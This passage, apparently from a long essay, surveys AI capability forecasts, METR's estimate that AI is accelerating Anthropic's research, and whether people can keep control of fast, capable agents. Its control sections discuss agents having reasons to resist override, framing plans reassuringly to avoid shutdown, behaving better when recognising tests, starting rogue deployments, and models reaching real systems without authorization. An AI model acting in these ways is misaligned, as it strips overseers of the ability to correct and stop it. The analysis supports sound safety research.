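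Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance of fast progress, which would give machines a 90 percent chance of leading on each dimension by 2028. Otherwise progress is slow, and the chance for each is 10 percent. Each dimension still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30 percent. Multiplying the five separate probabilities would give only about 3 percent.

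Multiplying the separate probabilities for each dimension can also give too high an estimate, because some dimensions trade off against each other. Longer reasoning can make answers more accurate but also more expensive. If a developer could beat people on accuracy or on cost by 2028, but not on both, the probability of beating them on both would be zero. Forecasters can do better by writing down a few scenarios for overall progress, estimating every dimension within each scenario, and then combining the estimates.

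### Milestones that combine quality, speed and cost

Another approach is to forecast a single event that requires machines to lead on several dimensions at once. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, does this for a series of milestones. One is a superhuman coder, which can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all the intellectual work in AI research. A program that wrote flawless code but was too expensive to run in many copies would meet neither definition.

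The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, now defines similar milestones by what a company would prefer. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company's preference combines quality, speed and cost, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose weights for them. This definition also leaves a lot of room for strength on one dimension to offset weakness on another, since a company might prefer slightly worse code that arrives a hundred times sooner.

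*AI 2027* described a progression from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, which would put the progression between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

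### How recent forecasts turned out

In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from a horizon of about five hours and a doubling time of a little over six months, then adjusted her estimate upward in case the recent faster trend continued. By March she thought the forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

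The reported work-week horizon in November was already at the top of her January range. But it was well short of 100 hours, and another month at the current doubling time would bring it only to about 50. Her revision may therefore have gone too far, although human task times are too uncertain for anyone to be sure.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

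The table combines some of Todd's results with Cotra's January forecast and the ARC Prize Foundation's expectation about exploration. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts are Todd's own, and were more bullish than most. (LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.)

| Dimension | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
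| Accuracy | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Creativity, in mathematics | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Autonomy | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Autonomy | 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November 2026 |
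| Learning speed | Machines keep needing more actions than people in new games | GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many by September 2026 |

All of these forecasts were too slow. The largest miss was in mathematics, where Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. More generally, he says that his early forecasts often averaged the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one after it, and that he didn't appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

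None of these forecasts covered cost per task, so they are little help in predicting efficiency. They also mostly covered work with clear answers rather than open-ended tasks, where models are weaker.

Some forecasts overestimated how quickly machines would become autonomous in real work. Naam calculates that the task lengths forecast in *AI 2027*, at 80 percent success, are more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google measured internally, and that the gap with OpenAI's figures widened between June and October. The ratio probably exaggerates the error, but forecasters clearly predicted test results either too cautiously or more accurately than they predicted how much work agents could take over.

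### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important recent evidence for forecasters concerns the speed of AI research and development (R&D). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

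METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the ratio to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

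Unreleased models make a difference here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate, but the internal ones rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential information could help other AI developers. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment on the central points, including the 80 percent. METR is a credible judge, and in May METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. But a doubling on an index of well-specified tasks doesn't mean that progress doubles on all five dimensions.

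### The AI Futures Project's latest dates

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They now define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

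The group used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
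| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because the methods share much of their evidence, and most of it comes from one company. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, and that staff may overstate their own speed-ups. They infer an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's report, but even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up at least that large by November 2026. They couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why the model had failed to predict METR's result.

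The February date comes from the small fraction of runs that passed this filter. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates became later. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must already be making researchers far more than twice as fast. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. If each normally supplies half, then doubling total progress without faster growth in computing requires software to supply three times as much as before.

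Discovering better software takes both labor and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labor when computing stays fixed. Tripling the speed of software progress would therefore require nine times the labor. Her range is four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times now, because the easiest improvements are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

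If better AI speeds up researchers further, they can build still better AI sooner, and a forecast that assumes a constant rate of progress will give dates that are too late. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

But a shortage of computing could hold research back. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, ten times the labor makes software progress only about 3.2 times as fast. Judgment is another possible bottleneck. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

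Progress accelerates if each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months and makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next requires 1.3 times as much work, it takes 10.4 months, and progress accelerates. If it requires 1.8 times as much, it takes 14.4 months, and progress slows despite the faster research.

We can't tell from METR's headline figure whether the pace of improvement is still rising, because the figure compares one recent year with the period before it. A pace that doubled once and then stayed constant could produce the same average as one that is still rising. Repeating the assessment every few months would help distinguish the two, especially if METR also published how much additional work each improvement required.

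## Judging whether a lead on several dimensions makes a system hard to control

A machine that leads people on all five dimensions might still follow their instructions. A chief executive can overrule or dismiss the company's lawyers even though they know far more law. To judge whether people could control such a machine in a similar way, we need to know what control requires and how a lead on each dimension affects it.

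### Five requirements for control

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that people could not control a superintelligence. It defines "meaningful human control" by five requirements, which the table applies to an agent that orders stock for a supermarket chain.

| Requirement | What the manager has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Understand the system | Find out why the agent doubled the order for milk |
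| Change its goals | Tell it to reduce waste instead of cost, and have it do so |
| Bound its behavior | Prevent it from exceeding the budget or signing a lease |
| Override its decisions | Cancel an order before the truck leaves |
| Shut it down | Switch it off and still keep the shelves stocked |

Control is different from alignment, which roughly means that a system's goals match what people want. An agent that ordered the right stock while ignoring every instruction would be aligned but not controlled.

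To control a system, people need enough information to recognize a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). They don't need to approve every action. Limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures can provide much of this control. But the authority to shut a system down is of little use to an organization that can't continue essential services without it. If the supermarket chain has dismissed all its human buyers, the manager can still switch the system off, but no one will be left to do the buying.

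*Human Control* (2023) makes this point formally, defining a person as "vigilant" if they request a shutdown whenever they expect it to be better than letting the system continue. Suppose an agent's bad orders waste $2 million a month, but switching it off would cost $5 million a month in lost sales. A vigilant manager would leave the agent in charge, even though it would obey a shutdown instruction, because the company has come to depend on it.

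### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning competence at mental tasks. He considers systems with only one or two of these properties manageable, although those with two need more care. The missing property gives people a way to control the system. A highly intelligent, general chatbot that can't act alone needs a person to carry out its advice, and a chess program can only play chess. An agent that acts alone on all kinds of tasks but does them badly is easy to outwit.

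Together, Aguirre's two essays make an argument with roughly these premises:

1. A system that lacks at least one of the three properties remains manageable.
2. A system high in all three will sometimes have reason to resist control.
3. If it resists, it will win, because it is faster and better at strategy.
4. Even if it never resists, people can't follow its work well enough for their control to mean much.
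5. Competition will push companies and governments to build such systems, and to hand decisions to them, before anyone knows how to control them.

Aguirre concludes that nobody should build such systems until their developers can guarantee the systems' security. Premises 2 and 3 describe one way of losing control and premise 4 describes another, so a critic who shows that AI won't resist must still answer premise 4.

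The first premise is too strong as it stands, because it in effect makes the danger depend on the lowest of the three scores. It seems more accurate to say that a missing property limits how much harm a system can do when control fails. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because faulty software placed orders faster than the staff could find the fault. The software was neither general nor intelligent, yet people couldn't override it in time. Its narrowness did limit the damage, since it could only trade shares.

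Aguirre's properties only partly overlap with the forecasters' five dimensions. Learning speed, creativity and accuracy all belong to what he calls intelligence. His definition of AGI also requires generality, which isn't one of the five, so a program that beat people on every dimension, but only at designing antennas, wouldn't qualify.

### Fifty times as fast

*Control Inversion* compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than the executive does. A year passes at the company in what feels to the executive like a week.

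The same ratio makes office work hard to supervise. In an eight-hour shift, an agent that works 50 times as fast as a person does work that would take the person 400 hours. If checking the work takes a tenth of that time, a supervisor needs 40 hours to check one shift. The firm can hire five supervisors or let one supervisor check a fifth of the work.

Checking a random fifth of an agent's decisions is a good way to find common errors. If the agent makes 20 bad decisions in a shift, the supervisor has a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. But if it makes a single disastrous decision, the supervisor has an 80 percent chance of missing it.

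Alarms have a similar weakness. If a person takes ten minutes to notice an alarm and respond, the agent can do more than eight hours' work in that time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, may fail with agents because some of their actions can't be reversed. For example, restoring yesterday's database may not help a bank recover money that has left the country.

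Today's agents are only several times as fast as people on the tasks METR has timed. But 50 copies working at human speed produce 400 hours of work in an eight-hour shift, as much as one agent working 50 times as fast. People would have more time to interrupt any one copy than to interrupt the faster agent, but they would have to find and stop all 50.

The low cost of using a model adds to the pressure to drop expert review, which a manager looking for savings would cut first. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt cost about 32 times as much as the best model's, so even a review at a tenth of the expert's cost would be more than three times as expensive as the work being checked.

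### What the other leads do to control

Fast learning can make test results out of date, because a system that learns on the job may have new skills a month after its test. If it learns by keeping notes, its owner can read them, though notes in a private shorthand like the one GPT-6 Astra developed for games would be harder to follow. Fast learning also helps with control, because a system that needs one correction instead of a hundred is easier to redirect.

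Tests also go out of date when developers replace the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models the company had on July 15, and METR published a review of the report's misalignment section on October 20. At the doubling rate reported in November, the length of the longest tasks AI could complete would have nearly doubled between those dates.

A creative system is harder to restrict with rules, because people have to write the rules before they know what it will try. If the supermarket forbids any order above $10,000, the agent can split a large order into ten small ones. Listing the permitted actions is safer than listing the forbidden ones, but even 20 permitted actions can form 3.2 million sequences of five, too many for people to check for harmful combinations.

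Boundaries can also fail without ingenuity by the machine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

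A system's accuracy discourages people from overriding it. Suppose a system makes the right yes-or-no decision 99 percent of the time, its supervisor does so 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the system is right in 11 cases out of 12. A supervisor who overrides it at every disagreement will cause many more errors than they prevent. Sensible supervisors learn to defer, so the system's rare errors go uncorrected, including any that are far more serious than usual.

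A system's ability to work on its own doesn't remove any checkpoints until its owner lets it skip them. Owners tend to allow this, as experienced users of Claude Code did. A person who approves a 100-step job after every ten steps has ten chances to change its course, while someone who sees only the finished job has one, and by then the money may already be spent. People who see only finished jobs also stop learning how the work is done, so they gradually become less able to understand or replace the system.

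These effects can reinforce each other. The owner of a fast agent could slow it down enough for one supervisor to check everything, but has little reason to if the agent is nearly always right. A fast agent that was often wrong would probably lose its permissions within a week.

### Is ability the same as motive?

A common objection is that ability does not give a system a motive to resist. Stockfish could beat anyone at chess, but it has no goal of stopping people from closing the program. The objection denies premise 2, that a very capable system will sometimes have reason to resist.

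*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a system can have a reason to resist being overridden without wanting power or fearing death. An agent with the goal of shipping 1,000 parcels will ship fewer if someone switches it off, and being switched off would hinder almost any other goal too. Anything that makes an override less likely therefore helps the agent, other things being equal. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already made a similar point about systems that people want to deactivate or use for something else, and *The Veto Variable* traces the idea to earlier work by Steve Omohundro and Bostrom.

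The argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled, that the goal doesn't depend on the welfare of the person holding the off switch, and that the agent sees no useful information in an override about its goal or its own mistakes. The last assumption seems the most doubtful. If a manager stops the parcels because the address list is wrong, a sensible agent learns that the manager didn't want them shipped.

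Whether real agents respond in this way depends on how developers train them. *The Veto Variable* adds that concern for human welfare wouldn't be enough, because an agent can make an override less likely without hurting anyone, for example by describing every plan in the most reassuring terms. The objection therefore refutes the claim that every capable system will resist control, but it doesn't show that any particular system won't. It also doesn't affect premise 4, because people can lose track of a helpful system too.

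### Does superior ability bring power?

One objection denies premise 3, that superior ability wins, on the grounds that chess players haven't lost any power to Stockfish and accountants are still in charge of their spreadsheets. These examples show that a program can outperform people without gaining power over them, but both programs are narrow, so Aguirre can accept the examples without changing his view. Shareholders are a closer comparison, since they control companies whose staff know far more about the business than they do. But staff work at human speed, need their wages and have to answer to the courts, and these limits may not apply to an AI system.

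Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like people thousands of years ago, and owe their far greater power to knowledge, tools and institutions. On this view, an AI system's power depends on the money, equipment and legal permissions people give it, which they can withhold however capable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

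They also doubt premise 5, that competition will take priority over control. They argue that businesses don't want products they can't control, and point to self-driving cars, where Waymo outlasted less careful rivals. According to Skorburg's *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), Waymo spent more than a decade preparing before it opened its driverless service to the public. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

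Skorburg thinks language-model agents reached the public with impressive abilities but poor reliability. He believes this gap protects us from an AI takeover for now, but expects it to close. He worries more about companies rebuilding their work around AI as the gap closes, which could make AI systems indispensable even if none of them seeks power.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability doesn't turn into power by itself. But a system that is good at earning money or persuading people can obtain resources that nobody planned to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the 2026 donation experiment, AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so the result doesn't refute their prediction,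 but the prediction looks less likely to be right than it did in 2025.

Market pressure also discourages frequent, visible failures much better than rare ones. A car company that has a crash every week loses its customers, but a company whose system has a small chance of causing a catastrophe each year may sell very well until one happens.

### Can AI do the checking?

Overseers also get help from AI, but premise 4 assumes that people have to follow the system's work by themselves. When Anthropic searched its records for more incidents like the four described above, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and an initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 working years to review those.

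In the example of the fast agent, a program that did nine-tenths of the checking would reduce the supervisor's 40 hours to four. But it is hard to know whether the checker and the agent have the same blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of bad actions, only 1 percent get past both when their errors are unrelated, but copies of one model may miss the same 10 percent. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, also relied on AI agents. It missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident, and the company found them only while preparing records for METR.

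A related objection is that accuracy can make a system easier to trust. People use calculators without following the internal steps, and they don't feel out of control as a result. This objection also contradicts premise 4, because someone who can rely on the results doesn't need to follow the work.

This is a good objection when the concern is honest mistakes, especially if the system is well calibrated. Suppose the fast agent flags the doubtful fifth of its work, and nearly all its mistakes are in that fifth. The supervisor can then check every doubtful item in exactly one eight-hour shift. But accuracy and calibration are poor evidence about what a system would do if it had something to hide, because it could work accurately until the moment it misbehaved.

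### METR's reviews of real systems

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The report sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against countermeasures. This is awkward for anyone who relies on the argument that ability is not motive, because the agents plausibly had a motive and clearly lacked the ability to make a deployment robust. METR expected that ability to improve substantially in the following months.

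In October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

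The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

If this judgment is right, the July models were safe mostly because they couldn't do enough damage, and that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. We can therefore learn very little from their record about whether later models will be safe. The review doesn't show that later models will be dangerous, and they may also be safe, but the July models' record is no reason to deploy them.

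An earlier review had a similar limitation. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". Its confidence depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is much weaker evidence about a successor than about the model itself. METR also worried that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognized them as tests.

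In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to pass them.

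### Why agents in teams checked less

Control can also fail when no system is resisting it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Catching enough cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, for an average of at least $1,445. Each agent or team had to decide how much safety to give up to lower costs.

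The basic team had one project manager and eight programmers, each working on a separate part. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent, and the table shows by how much.

| Model | Team's shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

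Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the shortfall to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they discovered harm less often. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some treated it as another agent's job. In a statistical model covering all five models, single agents led teams by 24 points, but the lead fell to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Another Claude model labeled these behaviors from the transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

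A second task was to recommend news articles, the most popular of which were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap here. An owner therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability or from its results on a different task.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to name one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

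These results count against the hope that adding AI checkers automatically increases oversight. They also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because reorganizing the team restored most of the lost safety without changing the model. They don't show that teams of agents would resist people, since every agent in the study was trying to cooperate. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and chose their two programming tasks because earlier research had already found a gap there. The results showed no clear trend across models, so they don't indicate whether future teams will check more or less.

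### What Tool AI would give up

Aguirre's first premise leads him to propose, in *Keep the Future Human*, that developers build only "Tool AI", which stays low on at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. The first three rows of the table list ways to build Tool AI, and the last two apply the same approach to efficiency and learning.

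| Limit | What it does for control | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: a person approves the work at checkpoints | People can override decisions before they take effect | Most of the speed |
| Generality: separate systems for separate fields | Testers have fewer situations to cover, and failures stay in one field | Solutions that connect several fields |
| Intelligence: no system far above human experts | People can follow the work and notice evasion | Discoveries that people couldn't make |
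| Efficiency: a cap on working speed | Reviewers can keep up | Output |
| Learning: the system keeps no notes between jobs | Earlier tests stay valid for longer | Improvement on the job |

In the example of the fast agent, one supervisor can check 80 hours of work in a shift, so full review would slow the agent from 50 times human speed to ten. The firm would lose four-fifths of the output but still get ten times what one person would produce. That seems a good trade for a firm that designs bridges, but it would be a bad one for defending a computer network against attackers whose agents don't wait for approval.

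Limiting an AI system's generality barely reduces its usefulness when the goal is narrow, such as designing a drug. Eric Drexler made a related argument in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former University of Oxford research center. He expected self-rewriting agents to become easier to build but less useful, because by then people would have very powerful AI capabilities without them. The argument is weaker for work that crosses many fields, such as running a hospital, which involves medicine, law, staffing and money. Someone has to coordinate the separate tools, and if another AI does it, the combined system may be general.

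These limits also differ in how easily an owner can undo them. Anyone running a capable, general model can make it more autonomous by changing its harness and removing the need for human approval, and firms will be tempted to do this if their rivals have. Making a narrow model general usually takes a lot more training, which is expensive and easier for a regulator to notice. Regulators therefore need rules about how people use AI to limit autonomy, and rules about what developers build to limit generality or intelligence.

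Agents can complete far longer tasks than they could when Aguirre wrote *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. They haven't caused a catastrophe, so any dangerous combination of the three properties probably lies above the level of today's agents, though nobody knows how far above. Adopting Tool AI today would mean removing abilities from products people already use, which is much harder than never adding them.
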